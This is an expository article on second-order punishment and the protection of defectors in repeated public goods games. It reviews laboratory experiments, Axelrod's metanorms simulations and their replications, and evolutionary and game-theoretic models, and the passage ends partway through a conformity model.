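# Second-order punishment and the protection of defectors in repeated games

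## Defection, punishment and punishment of the second order

Many groups depend on contributions that each member would rather leave to the others. Members who contribute sometimes punish those who do not, known as defectors, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Game theorists and experimental economists study this behaviour in repeated games, in which players face the same choice over many rounds and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players may also punish someone for having punished another player, or for having punished nobody. Researchers call both "second-order punishment", although punishing a player who left a defector alone puts pressure on defectors, while punishing a player who punished a defector protects them.

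*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) recalls that during the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities expelled strike breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. The strikers might have punished a choirmaster who let a strike breaker go on singing. The strike breaker's brothers might have punished a singer who led the expulsion. In both cases someone would have suffered for how they handled a punishment, but the first would have left the strike breaker worse off and the second better off.

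### The game in numbers

The usual laboratory version is the public goods game. Four players each receive an endowment of 20 tokens per round. Each decides, without seeing what the others choose, how many tokens to keep and how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so that every token in it returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who paid in nothing. A player's earnings for the round are

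earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. A player who cares only about money therefore keeps everything, whatever the others do. If all four do this, each ends the round with 20. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each ends with 32. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot holds 60 and each player receives 24 from it. The three contributors end with 24, and the fourth player, who kept the original 20, ends with 44.

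That fourth player is a defector, or what experimenters often call a "free rider": someone who breaks the cooperative rule of the game, here by contributing nothing while sharing in what others contribute. As the only defector, the player earns 12 more than the 32 they would have earned by contributing, and each of the other three earns 8 less.

Punishment adds a second stage to the round. The players see what everyone contributed, and each may then buy punishment points against any of the others. The fee is what a point costs the buyer, and the fine is what it takes from the target. A fee of 1 and a fine of 3 is a common choice, although Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, notes that experimenters use this ratio without justifying it. At that rate, four points take 12 from the lone defector and leave 32, the same as contributing would have earned. A fifth point makes defecting less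 profitable than contributing. Paying to reduce someone's earnings because of how that person acted in the underlying game is called first-order punishment.

### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

Fehr and Gächter ran the experiment that most later work uses as its baseline in early 1996, with 112 students, and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. Each student played ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without. Some played in groups that stayed together (the "partners"), others in groups that changed at random every round (the "strangers"). The instructions described punishment neutrally, as assigning "points".

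Everyone knew that each game would last ten rounds. If all players are purely selfish, nobody pays the fee to punish in round ten, because no later round could repay it. Nobody therefore fears punishment in round ten, and nobody contributes. The same argument then applies to round nine and to every round before it, so nobody contributes or punishes at any point in the game.

The students, however, contributed much more when there was a punishment stage. Strangers contributed an average of 3.7 tokens without it and 11.5 with it, while partners contributed 7.5 without it and 17.0 with it. The gap between the two conditions widened over time. In the last round without punishment, 75 percent of the strangers and 53 percent of the partners contributed nothing. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners contributed all 20 tokens.

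The punishment went mostly to low contributors. A partner whose contribution fell 14 to 20 tokens short of the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Each point took 10 percent of the target's earnings from the round, which was harsher on defectors than a flat deduction. The punisher's fee rose from 1 for a single point to 30 for ten. A lone defector with 44 tokens would lose 4.4 to each point, while a contributor with 24 would lose only 2.4. One point from each of the three contributors, at a fee of 1 each, would have left the defector with 30.8. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, regard percentage fines of this kind as a confound, because they also suit a player who only wants to catch up with the top earner.

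In a second experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter used a flat fee of 1 and a fine of 3. Contributions rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it, as shown in the textbook chart *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. The main finding therefore does not seem to depend on the percentage tariff.

How the punishments worked is less certain. In the first experiment, when partners who had contributed less than their full endowment received punishment points, they raised their contribution in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Raihani and Bshary object that such figures do not separate the effect of the fine from the effect of the other players' contributions. Someone who gave little while the others gave a lot may give more next time simply to match them, and they report that in two-player studies that control for this, the extra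 effect of punishment on defectors disappears. This is a good objection to inferring that a particular fine caused a particular change in behaviour, but it has less force against another of Fehr and Gächter's observations. Six groups of partners first played ten rounds without punishment, and all six contributed more in round eleven, when punishment was introduced, than they had in round one, before anyone had been punished. Much of the effect of punishment probably came from the prospect of it.

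The students contributed more with punishment but earned less on average. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, reanalysed the data from the first experiment and found that partners earned an average of 24.48 per round without punishment and 23.74 with it. Strangers earned 22.24 and 18.98. By the last round, partners were earning about 20 percent more with punishment than without, but this did not make up for the early rounds, when fees and fines far exceeded the gains from extra contributions. Some of the money also went on antisocial punishment, in which players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had.

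### Who pays for the punishment

The four players are Ann, Ben, Carla and Dan, and each punishment point again costs the buyer a flat fee of 1 and the target a fine of 3. Dan defects and the others contribute everything. Only Ann punishes Dan, buying four points against him. She ends the round with 20, Ben and Carla with 24 each, and Dan with 32.

Suppose Dan responds to the punishment by contributing in the next round. Ann, Ben and Carla then each earn 32 tokens instead of 24, though only Ann paid the fee of 4 to punish him. Punishing Dan is therefore itself a public good. Ben and Carla are second-order free riders because they cooperate but leave the cost of punishing defectors to someone else. If players tend to copy whoever earns most, they are more likely to copy Ben and Carla than Ann. Punishers then become rare, and Dan can go back to keeping his tokens. An explanation of cooperation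 that relies on punishment must also explain why people punish.

Roberts thinks that theorists have exaggerated this problem for repeated games. Ann did, after all, get back more than she paid. His argument runs as follows. Let *c* be the net cost to a player of one unit of cooperation and *b* the benefit of that unit to each of the others. A defector who responds sensibly to fines will switch to cooperating once the fines exceed the cost of cooperating, so a fine of *q* buys *q*/*c* units of cooperation, each of them worth *b* to the punisher. With a fee of *p*, punishing pays when

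*q* × *b* / *c* > *p*.

In the four-player game, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.6, so each token spent on the fee returns 2 tokens, which matches Ann's 8 tokens for a fee of 4. In Roberts's own example, a three-player game with a doubled pot, each token returns 6.

Ann would still prefer Ben to punish Dan. But if neither Ben nor anyone else will, she does better to punish Dan herself than to let him keep defecting. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and Raihani and Bshary suggest that it describes punishment more often than the public-good account does. Roberts expects punishers and non-punishers to settle into a stable mixture, since each further punisher adds less once somebody is already punishing.

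All this requires that Dan respond and that enough rounds remain for him to do so. In a last round, or among people who will never meet again, Ann earns nothing back from her 4 tokens. Yet Fehr and Gächter ran extra sessions in which no two students met twice, and students punished even in the final round. They also asked 33 other students how angry and annoyed they would be on meeting a player who had given 2 tokens when everyone else had given between 14 and 18. The median rating was 6 on a scale of 7. Answers about an imagined meeting are weak evidence, but anger seems a likelier explanation for the final-round punishment than the hope of future earnings.

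The argument also depends on Dan not retaliating. Suppose he answers Ann's four points with two of his own, which cost him 2 tokens and her 6. Her punishment has now cost her 10 tokens, more than the 8 she gains from a single round of his contributions. If the prospect of further retaliation keeps her from punishing him again, Dan has paid 2 tokens once to keep collecting an extra 12 per round. Roberts models retaliation simply, by assuming that a full cycle of punishment and revenge leaves the two sides with equal losses. Each token spent on punishing then still returns 2 in his three-player game, but the same formula gives a return of 0.67 in the four-player game, so a player in Ann's position loses by punishing. The case for self-interested punishment therefore looks rather fragile in the game that Fehr and Gächter made standard, once players can punish the punisher.

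### The acts called second-order punishment

Second-order punishment means punishing a player for how they punished or for failing to punish. The definition covers acts with opposite consequences for Dan.

| Who receives the second-order punishment | Example | Does it help defectors? |
|---|---|---|
| A player who failed to punish a defector | Ann fines Ben for leaving Dan to her | No. It gives Ben a reason to punish Dan next time |
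| A justified punisher, who punished a defector | Dan, or a friend of Dan's, fines Ann | Yes. It makes punishing Dan more expensive |
| An unjustified punisher, who punished a cooperator | Dan fines Carla, who contributed everything, and Ben fines Dan for it | No. It makes attacks on cooperators more expensive |

Theorists have traditionally answered the second-order free rider by fining non-punishers. Ben saved 4 tokens by leaving Ann to punish Dan, and two punishment points against Ben take 6 tokens from him. A group whose members regularly fine non-punishers has a metanorm, a norm about enforcement, and Robert Axelrod's metanorms game is the best-known model of one. But Ann has to pay for these two points as well, and Carla can leave that expense to her too.

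Fining a justified punisher is a form of counter-punishment, which means punishing someone for having punished. When Dan fines Ann, he acts in his own interest, though other defectors also benefit if she stops punishing. When a third player fines her on Dan's behalf, this is protection of a defector, that is, an act by a third player that reduces the punishment a defector can expect or compensates the defector for it. Protection need not involve punishment, since a friend who gave Dan 12 tokens after Ann's fine would undo its effect just as fully.

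Fining people who punish without justification helps cooperators, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed an experiment mainly to see whether people would do it. They observe that the evolutionary theorists who emphasised second-order punishment had considered only the punishment of people who fail to punish. Theoretical and experimental results about "second-order punishment" can therefore concern different acts. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated such acts by varying whether players could avenge fines against themselves and whether they could punish others for how they had treated third parties. Their subjects avenged fines and punished people who had failed to punish, and the revenge lowered contributions by more than the enforcement raised them.

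### What repetition and traceable identities add

None of these acts is possible in a single round with a single punishment stage, because the game ends before anyone can respond. Adding a round or a stage makes them possible. It also gives players a motive to respond, since they may deter others from acting the same way later. But a player who wants to respond to a particular punishment needs to know who imposed it, and a bystander needs to know what the target had done before judging whether the punishment was justified.

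Fehr and Gächter deliberately withheld most of the information that players would need to punish a punisher. Even among partners, each student's screen listed the other three contributions in a new random order every round, and students learned only the total number of points against them, not who had assigned them. A partner who lost tokens in one round could not tell who was responsible or identify that person in the next. The player could only guess that the high contributors had done it and fine one of them. Fehr and Gächter call this "blind revenge" and list it among the possible reasons why high contributors received any points at all. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point out that only the target of a fine could observe it in experiments of this type, so bystanders who wished to punish the punisher would also have had to guess whom to fine. The high contributions in the baseline thus come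 from a setting in which punishers were unusually safe from retaliation.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1992 by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups stayed together for a number of rounds that the players did not know in advance, and individuals could build up reputations. According to Fehr and Gächter, the players based their punishments on those reputations.

Cinyabuguma and colleagues restored a different part of the record by showing subjects, after every third round, how much each player had taken from below-average, average and above-average contributors. Subjects could then buy punishment points based on that list alone. The list helps cooperators identify players who fine high contributors or never fine low ones, but it is just as useful to defectors who want to know which players to discourage.

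## Punishing those who fail to punish

Ann would have less reason to stop punishing Dan if Ben and Carla lost money when they left the punishing to her. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this idea in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his basic model, where punishing is voluntary and lowers the punisher's payoff, a norm against defection tended to fail. When he also let agents punish those who had seen a defection and not punished it, the norm held in every run. Later researchers ran this second version for much longer and found that the norm sometimes collapsed, although they disagree about how often.

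### Axelrod's norms game

The simulation contains 20 agents, which neither reason nor learn. Two numbers, boldness and vengefulness, determine how each agent behaves. Each ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh. Whenever an agent can defect, the program draws a random number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than *S*, so an agent with a boldness of 2/7 defects at about two opportunities in seven, when few others are likely to notice. An agent that sees a defection punishes the defector with a probability equal to its own vengefulness.

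A defection raises the defector's payoff by 3 and lowers the payoff of each of the other 19 agents by 1. Each agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to that agent's vengefulness. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the defector's by 9. Cooperating changes nobody's payoff.

After each agent has had four opportunities to defect, the program replaces the population. Agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program then brings the number of agents back to 20, though Axelrod did not specify how. Six binary digits encode each agent's boldness and vengefulness, and each digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping when copied, so the population has an average of slightly more than one mutation per generation.

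Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) recount in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* that Axelrod ran this game five times, for 100 generations each, and got three outcomes. Two runs ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, so the norm had collapsed. One ended with vengeful agents that hardly ever defected. In the other two, boldness and vengefulness were both low, so there was little defection but also hardly anyone who would have punished it.

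This peaceful state, with low boldness and low vengefulness, does not last. In one run by Mahmoud and colleagues, both stayed low until about the 60th generation, when a mutation produced a single bold agent. It gained 3 from each defection while every other agent lost 1. Nobody punished it, and its copies soon took over. Axelrod had concluded from his five runs that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) confirmed this in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm collapsed almost every time.

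### One defection in both games

Axelrod's remedy was to add a metanorm, under which an agent that sees a defection and does not punish it risks a fine itself. Apart from the defector, each of the other 18 agents notices the failure with the same probability *S* and, if it does, punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The fee for punishing is again 2, and the fine is again 9.

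Suppose Dan, Ann and Ben are three of the 20 agents. Dan has a boldness of 4/7 and the program draws an *S* of 0.3, so he defects. Six other agents see him. Ann punishes him, while Ben and four more do nothing. In the metanorms game, Ann also notices that Ben did nothing and fines him for it. To keep the sums short, suppose nobody fines anyone else.

| Agent | Behaviour | Payoff in the norms game | Payoff in the metanorms game |
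|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Defects | −6 | −6 |
| Ann | Punishes Dan, and Ben where the game allows it | −3 | −5 |
| Ben | Sees Dan defect and does nothing | −1 | −10 |
| An agent that saw nothing | None | −1 | −1 |

In the norms game Dan does badly, but Ben still finishes 2 points ahead of Ann, and over many defections this difference favours copies of Ben. The metanorm lowers Ann's score, since she now loses points for punishing Ben as well as Dan. But it lowers Ben's score much more, and the number of copies of each agent depends on its score relative to the others'.

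Punishing can be worthwhile for Ben even if the others are not very vengeful. If their average vengefulness is *V*, he can expect to lose 18 × 0.3 × *V* × 9, or about 49 × *V*, by standing by. This exceeds the 2 he would lose by punishing once *V* is above roughly 0.04.

The game has no third level of punishment, so an agent that ignores another's failure to punish a defector is not itself punished. Agents still punish such failures because Axelrod used one number, vengefulness, for both kinds of punishment. No agent in the simulation can readily punish defectors while sparing those who tolerate them. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link, because agents that obeyed the norm but did not enforce it would earn more. Axelrod's model therefore assumes a link that a theory of metanorms would have to explain.

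### Longer runs and other parameters

In all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, the agents were vengeful and rarely defected after 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo reproduced the result at 100 generations but continued the runs to a million. By then the norm had collapsed in nearly 70 percent of the runs, according to Mahmoud and colleagues. Initial conditions did not matter in the long run, because mutation can eventually turn any population into any other.

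The trouble starts when the norm is working well. Suppose every agent is fully vengeful. A defection puts the defector 4 ahead of each of the others, since it gains 3 and they lose 1. The defector then expects to pay 19 × 9 × *S*, or 171*S*, in fines, and each of the others expects to pay 2*S* in fees. Defecting therefore improves an agent's relative position only if

4 > 169*S*,

that is, if *S* is below about 2.4 percent. The defections that remain are the ones that hardly anyone sees. But an agent that does happen to see one is just as unlikely to attract notice by ignoring it. It can expect a loss of 18 × 9 × *S*, or 162*S*, which is less than the fee of 2 whenever *S* is below about 1.2 percent. Ignoring such a defection is cheaper than punishing it, even if everyone else is fully vengeful. As less vengeful agents spread, the expected fine for ignoring a defection falls and more defections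 become worth ignoring. Bolder agents then do better, and the norm goes.

Random drift has a similar effect. When boldness is so low that nobody defects, vengeful and forgiving agents earn the same payoff, and average vengefulness can drift to any level. A bold mutant may then appear when few agents are prepared to punish it.

Galan and Izquierdo also varied Axelrod's payoffs, which they thought extreme because an agent can gain 3 per round by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. They quote Yamagishi and Takahashi, two earlier modellers of norms, who remarked that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom at colleagues for not complaining about it. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the fee and the fine for second-order punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. Mahmoud and colleagues find this unsurprising, since punishing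 a defector still costs 2 and the fine for not doing so has fallen to 0.9. Their arithmetic is right, but the weak fines are the more relevant case if people do punish inaction as mildly as Yamagishi and Takahashi suggest.

By contrast, raising the gain from defection from 3 to 10 made the norm more secure, and it held in almost all runs. Agents then find it worth defecting up to an *S* of about 6.5 percent, so more defections happen where others can see them. Agents that fail to punish are caught more often as a result, which means occasional defections can help a norm last.

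The rule for copying agents also matters. Galan and Izquierdo tried three alternatives to Axelrod's rule that also favour successful agents. One picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher payoff, repeating this twenty times. All three added more random variation to each generation than Axelrod's rule did, and the norm collapsed sooner. Under the random-pair rule, the long-run probability of collapse was close to one.

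### Why two replications disagreed

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for a million generations, and the norm collapsed in only 128 runs, or 13 percent. They traced most of the gap between their results and Galan and Izquierdo's to one case that Axelrod's description handles badly. When nobody defects, every agent scores zero, so the average and the standard deviation are also zero. Read literally, Axelrod's rule then gives every agent two copies, because every score is at least one standard deviation above the average. Galan and Izquierdo followed this reading and removed half the copies at random, while Mahmoud and colleagues made one copy of each agent.

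The random removal can change a population a great deal in one generation. In an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, a population in which nobody is bold has five agents with a vengefulness of 0, four with 0.8 and eleven with 1. One generation later the counts are eight, five and seven, and average vengefulness has dropped from 0.71 to 0.55, although nobody has defected. Repeated losses of this kind give a bold mutant a chance to spread. Vengefulness can also drift upwards in the same way, but over a long run, one sufficiently deep fall when a bold mutant appears is enough for boldness to spread.

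A norm that has collapsed rarely recovers. Suppose one fully vengeful mutant appears among 19 agents that always defect and never punish. In an average round, punishing defectors lowers the mutant's payoff by about 19, and punishing the agents that let them off lowers it by another 228. Its punishments lower each other agent's payoff by only about 58, so the mutant does worse than the rest and disappears.

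The effect of the mutation rate is less clear. Galan and Izquierdo found that cutting it to 0.1 percent per digit made collapse happen sooner, because populations could drift further between mutations. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same tendency, with 20 collapses in 50 runs of 400,000 generations, but no collapses when they cut the rate by another factor of ten. In sets of ten runs at different rates, the share of runs that collapsed peaked at 80 percent, at a mutation rate of around 0.5 percent. Ten runs per rate is a small sample, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave the exact relationship open.

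The figures of 13 and 70 percent depend on how a program breaks ties, so neither is an estimate for any real society. The mechanism seems more robust, because in both replications vengefulness decays while there is little or nothing to punish. To the objection that no society lasts a million generations, Galan and Izquierdo reply that a generation has no fixed length in real time in the model, and that Axelrod's claim was about whether metanorms prevent collapse rather than delay it. Runs of 100 generations were too short to distinguish prevention from delay.

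### Why almost any rule can be stable

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who model cultural evolution, argued in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* that punishing non-punishers can sustain any behavior, including cooperation. Their argument needs four premises.

1. The members of a group interact repeatedly, see what the others do, and can fine one another.
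2. Nearly all of them follow what Boyd and Richerson call a moralistic strategy. They do what the rule requires, fine anyone who breaks it, and treat a failure to fine as another way of breaking it.
3. The combined fines cost a member more than the member saves by breaking the rule or by not fining those who break it.
4. Strategies that earn more become more common.

A rare member who breaks the rule, or who obeys it but will not punish, then earns less than the moralists. Neither type can spread, so the rule is stable. This result does not depend on what the rule requires or whether it benefits the group.

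Suppose the rule in the four-player game with a fee of 1 and a fine of 3 obliges everyone to destroy 10 tokens per round. If Ann refuses, she saves 10, but the other three each buy two points against her and she loses 18. If Ben spared her, he would save his fee of 2, but the others would punish him in the same way and he would also lose 18. So all four go on destroying tokens, although each would be 10 better off per round without the rule.

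The second premise is the most demanding, because the argument shows that a rule persists once nearly everyone enforces it but not how nearly everyone came to do so. A lone moralist bears the same ruinous losses from punishing as the lone vengeful mutant in Axelrod's game. Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can spread from small beginnings when punishers privately gain more from punishing than they lose by it. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) note in *Why People Punish Defectors* that it then stops at a modest frequency. This outcome is much like the mixture of punishers and non-punishers that Roberts expects. The third premise can fail too, as it does in Axelrod's game when defections are so hard to see that nobody notices who ignored them.

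### A rule that protects defectors

The rule could also be to leave defectors alone. Players would then enforce it by fining anyone who fined a defector.

Suppose Ann again spends 4 tokens on punishing Dan, hoping to gain 8 from his contributions in the next round. Ben, Carla and Dan each buy two points against her, and she loses another 18. Ben contributes to the pot and would gain if Dan did too, but if he spares Ann to save 2 tokens, he can expect to lose 18 himself. He and Carla, who also cooperates, punish Ann because each fears being punished for sparing her. They thereby protect a defector, although neither likes him or gains from his defection.

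Once everyone expects this, nobody punishes Dan and nobody has to punish Ann. The group looks like one whose members don't bother to punish, and an observer could tell the two apart only if someone fined a defector. Without pressure to contribute, the group is likely to fall towards 20 tokens each instead of 32.

Boyd and Richerson's premises imply that a group using second-order punishment to protect defectors could persist, but they are not evidence that such a group exists. The possibility still means that second-order punishment cannot explain cooperation by itself, since it supports either cooperation or defection depending on which rule the group already enforces.

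### The same idea among patient players

Game theorists had reached a similar conclusion for rational players. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a general form of the folk theorem. If a game repeats without end and the players care enough about later rounds, any feasible outcome can arise in equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. With more than two players, the proof also requires that rewards and punishments can differ from player to player.

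The threat of punishment must be credible, which is difficult when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, the players hold down the payoff of anyone who departs from the plan for a set number of rounds. If Ben does not help to punish Dan for departing, the punishment starts again with Ben as the target, and if Carla does not help to punish Ben, it starts again with her. A single instruction, to punish whoever departed last, thus covers every order of punishment. With three or more players, those who carry out the punishment also receive slightly more afterwards than they would have as targets.

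Ben punishes because the losses he would suffer later outweigh the fee he would save now. If he cares little about later rounds, he refuses. Boyd and Richerson instead compare what a rare strategy earns with what the common one earns, and their agents need no foresight. In both cases, people punish without any desire to do so.

Adding a punishment stage to a public goods game can sustain outcomes worse than universal defection, including the rule that makes everyone destroy tokens, because players can force one another's payoffs lower. Ann could previously guarantee herself 20 tokens by keeping her endowment, but now three players who each buy four punishment points can take 36 tokens from her.

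Fudenberg and Maskin showed that equilibria in a long but finite game can come close to any of these outcomes if the players allow for a small chance that someone's payoffs are not the usual ones. Without that doubt, a known final round would seem to rule these outcomes out, because the threats lose their force in the last round and then in each earlier round in turn. The theorem does not show which outcome to expect, and patient players could either punish defectors or protect them.

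### Whether enforcement gets cheaper at each order

Henrich and Boyd accept the logic of an endless series of punishments but suspect that it is "a mathematical trick", since they doubt that people enforce norms at infinitely many levels. In their own model, the series stops after a fixed number of stages. Members of a group of *N* people first decide whether to contribute. They can then punish those who did not, then those who failed to punish, and so on. Nobody can punish a failure to punish at the last stage, so purely selfish people would not punish there. They would then have no reason to punish at the stage before, and so on back to the decision to contribute.

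In Henrich and Boyd's model, a slight tendency to conform prevents this. People mostly copy whoever earns most, but they also give some weight to what most others do. Even a tiny weight is enough if punishers earn only a little less than non-punishers, and Henrich and Boyd argue that this difference shrinks at each higher order of punishment.

Suppose nearly everyone contributes and punishes, but each person fails to do so by mistake with probability *e*. In a group of *N* people, a round then contains about *N* × *e* defections, so a first-order punisher pays about *N* × *e* × fee more than someone who never punishes. Second-order punishment is needed only when one person defects by mistake and another mistakenly fails to punish the defection, so its extra cost is about (*N* × *e*)² × fee. The cost of each further order is about *N* × *e* times that of the order before it. In a group of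 20 with an error rate of 1 percent and a fee of 1, the first three orders cost about 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008 per round.

With a fine of 3, first-order punishment can be sustained in this group if people give the majority's behaviour a weight of about 0.3 percent, and second-order punishment needs only about 0.07 percent. Conformity could sustain contributions without any punishment only if its weight exceeded one half, and at that strength no useful new practice would ever spread. Once conformity sustains the last stage of punishment, anyone who skips the previous stage loses money, and the same is true of each earlier stage, back to the contributions.

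The costs shrink this fast only if *N* × *e* is well below 1. In a group of 200 with the same error rate, about two people defect by mistake in an average round. Henrich and Boyd's approximation no longer works for a group that large. In their exact formula, each order of punishment multiplies the cost by 0.87, the probability that at least one of the 200 makes a mistake. The cost would take nearly thirty orders to fall to 0.04, which the group of 20 reaches at the second order.

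The model also treats every lapse as an accident. If two members of the group of 20 defect on purpose in every round, a punisher loses at least 2 per round instead of 0.2. If the defectors' friends also refuse to punish them, second-order punishment adds further regular losses. Henrich and Boyd's argument is therefore weakest for groups that contain a stable minority of defectors with allies.

Conformity also requires people to see what the majority does. In the group of 20, someone has to punish a defector in about one round in 5, a non-punisher in one round in 30, and a person who spared a non-punisher in one round in 165. Because higher-order punishment is so rarely needed, it takes little from punishers' payoffs, but it also gives newcomers almost nothing to copy. The model nevertheless keeps the strength of conformity the same at every order. Its account of conformity is more plausible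 for second-order punishment, which Denant-Boemont and colleagues observed in the laboratory, than for higher orders.

Rare defections have opposite effects in the two families of models. In Axelrod's game, they let vengefulness drift, because only payoffs act on it. In Henrich and Boyd's model, conformity moves people back towards punishing when payoffs hardly matter. Conformity would move people just as steadily towards leniency if most people were lenient, and a rule that protects defectors also needs little enforcement once few people try to punish them.

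Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that a group without cooperation or punishment is also stable in their model. They use differences between groups to explain why cooperation would prevail. Members of cooperative groups earn more, so people in neighbouring groups copy them, and richer groups may also grow faster or win wars. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) also combines competition between groups with the low cost of punishing rare defectors, and does not rely on higher orders of punishment. Both explanations need groups that compete or learn from one another. Nothing in these models would lead anyone in an isolated group that has come to protect its defectors to start punishing them.

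## Whether people punish those who fail to punish

Agents in Axelrod's model punish those who fail to punish defectors because a single number governs both kinds of punishment. Agents in Henrich and Boyd's model do so because they tend to copy the majority. Neither model shows that real people do this, and the experimental results conflict. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kiyonari and Barclay, 2008) found that people did not punish non-punishers. *Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) found that when people in India and the United Kingdom saw someone treat a defector more leniently than they had, they fined the more lenient person about half the time.

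### A dilemma with observers

Kamei and colleagues ran their experiment in 2021 and 2022 with 254 people at Newcastle University and 262 at Ashoka University in Sonipat, in northern India. Two members of each group played a prisoner's dilemma, which is a two-player version of the problem in the public goods game. Each had 40 points and chose whether to send 16 to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points they sent. If both sent their points, each ended with 72, and if both kept them, each ended with 40. If only one sent, the sender ended with 24 and the defector with 88. Defecting therefore left a player with 16 more points than cooperating, whatever the other player did.

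The remaining members of the group were observers, who each had 60 points regardless of what the two players did. They stated in advance how many punishment points, up to ten, they would buy against a cooperator or a defector in each possible outcome. For each punishment point, the observer paid a fee of 1 and the punished player was fined 3.

Some groups had one observer and others had three. In a third set of groups, the three observers saw how each had punished the players and could then punish one another, at the same fee and fine, in a final punishment stage.

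Everyone played once and anonymously, so an observer could not profit from a defector's better behaviour later. Defection had not hurt the observers, and the players could not retaliate against them. An observer who cared only about money would therefore have bought no points.

### What the observers did to defectors

In Newcastle, 83 percent of lone observers punished a defector who had exploited a cooperator, and they bought about 4 punishment points on average. With three observers, each bought only about 2.4, as one would expect if they left some of the punishing to the others. When the three could also fine one another, each bought about 3.3. Together they took 30 points from the defector, compared with 22 when they could not fine one another and 12 with a lone observer.

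The table shows what a player could expect to earn, after fines, if the other player cooperated.

| | One observer | Three observers | Three observers who could fine one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle, defecting | 76.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Newcastle, cooperating | 70.4 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Sonipat, defecting | 84.2 | 67.7 | 71.5 |
| Sonipat, cooperating | 72.0 | 66.9 | 63.9 |

A single observer in Newcastle made defection less profitable but still better than cooperation. Three observers made the two about equal, and three who could fine one another made cooperation better by 6.4 points when the other player cooperated. Defecting against a defector still earned 9.4 points more than cooperating, so a player in the last condition did better by cooperating only if the other player was more than about 59 percent likely to cooperate. The actual cooperation rate was 63 percent.

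These incentives did not produce more cooperation. In Newcastle, 67 percent of players cooperated with one observer, 81 percent with three, and 63 percent with three who could fine one another, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The players chose before any punishment took place, and they expected about the same punishment from each observer in all three conditions. The experiment had no repeated rounds in which they could learn otherwise, and Kamei and colleagues think cooperation might develop over such rounds.

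The evidence that second-order punishment made observers stricter is also weaker than the averages suggest. Kamei and colleagues compare groups with three observers to groups with one. Individual observers in the three-observer groups punished significantly less than lone observers when they could not fine one another, but not significantly less when they could. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two kinds of three-observer group would be, and the comparison depends on just 23 lone observers.

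### Whom the observers fined

To collect enough decisions, Kamei and colleagues showed each observer 30 combinations of what the players and the other two observers might have done. A computer had generated all but one or two of them, and the observers did not know which were real. Only their decisions in the real ones affected anyone's earnings.

The next table gives the share of cases in which one observer fined another for treating a defector more leniently, or a cooperator more harshly, than the first observer had.

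| What the other observer had done | Fined in Newcastle | Fined in Sonipat |
|---|---|---|
| Punished a defector less, after the defector had exploited a cooperator | 132 of 238 (55%) | 97 of 159 (61%) |
| Punished a defector less, after both players had defected | 56 of 119 (47%) | 42 of 94 (45%) |
| Punished a cooperator more, after both players had cooperated | 288 of 596 (48%) | 166 of 646 (26%) |
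| Punished a cooperator more, after the other player had defected | 276 of 613 (45%) | 200 of 672 (30%) |

At both universities, observers fined players who were lenient towards an exploiter significantly more often than they fined players who treated an exploiter differently. The evidence that observers punish leniency is weaker for cases where both players had defected.

"Leniency" in these figures includes punishing less than someone else did, as well as not punishing at all. If Ann bought six points against a defector and Ben bought four, the table counts Ben as lenient, although he paid to punish. The figures of 55 and 61 percent therefore do not measure how often people fine someone who did not punish at all.

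The many cases of harshness towards cooperators mostly reflect the computer's random combinations, so they don't show that observers often behaved this way. Some of these combinations were rather unlikely, so Kamei and colleagues repeated the analysis using only those that had arisen in at least one group and found the same pattern.

The results partly support Axelrod's assumption that the same agents punish defectors and those who tolerate them. People who had been stricter with an exploiter were often willing to pay again to fine a more lenient observer. But in Newcastle they chose not to in 45 percent of cases, so the link between the two kinds of punishment is much weaker in people than in the simulation.

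### A norm, or resentment over the fee

Kamei and colleagues explain the results by conformity. In their model, an observer dislikes paying to punish but also dislikes departing from what other observers do. Let *p* be the number of points the observer buys, *m* the average among the others, and *k* the strength of the wish to conform. In the simplest version, the observer's satisfaction is

−*p* − *k* × (*p* − *m*)²,

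which is highest when

*p* = *m* − 1/(2*k*).

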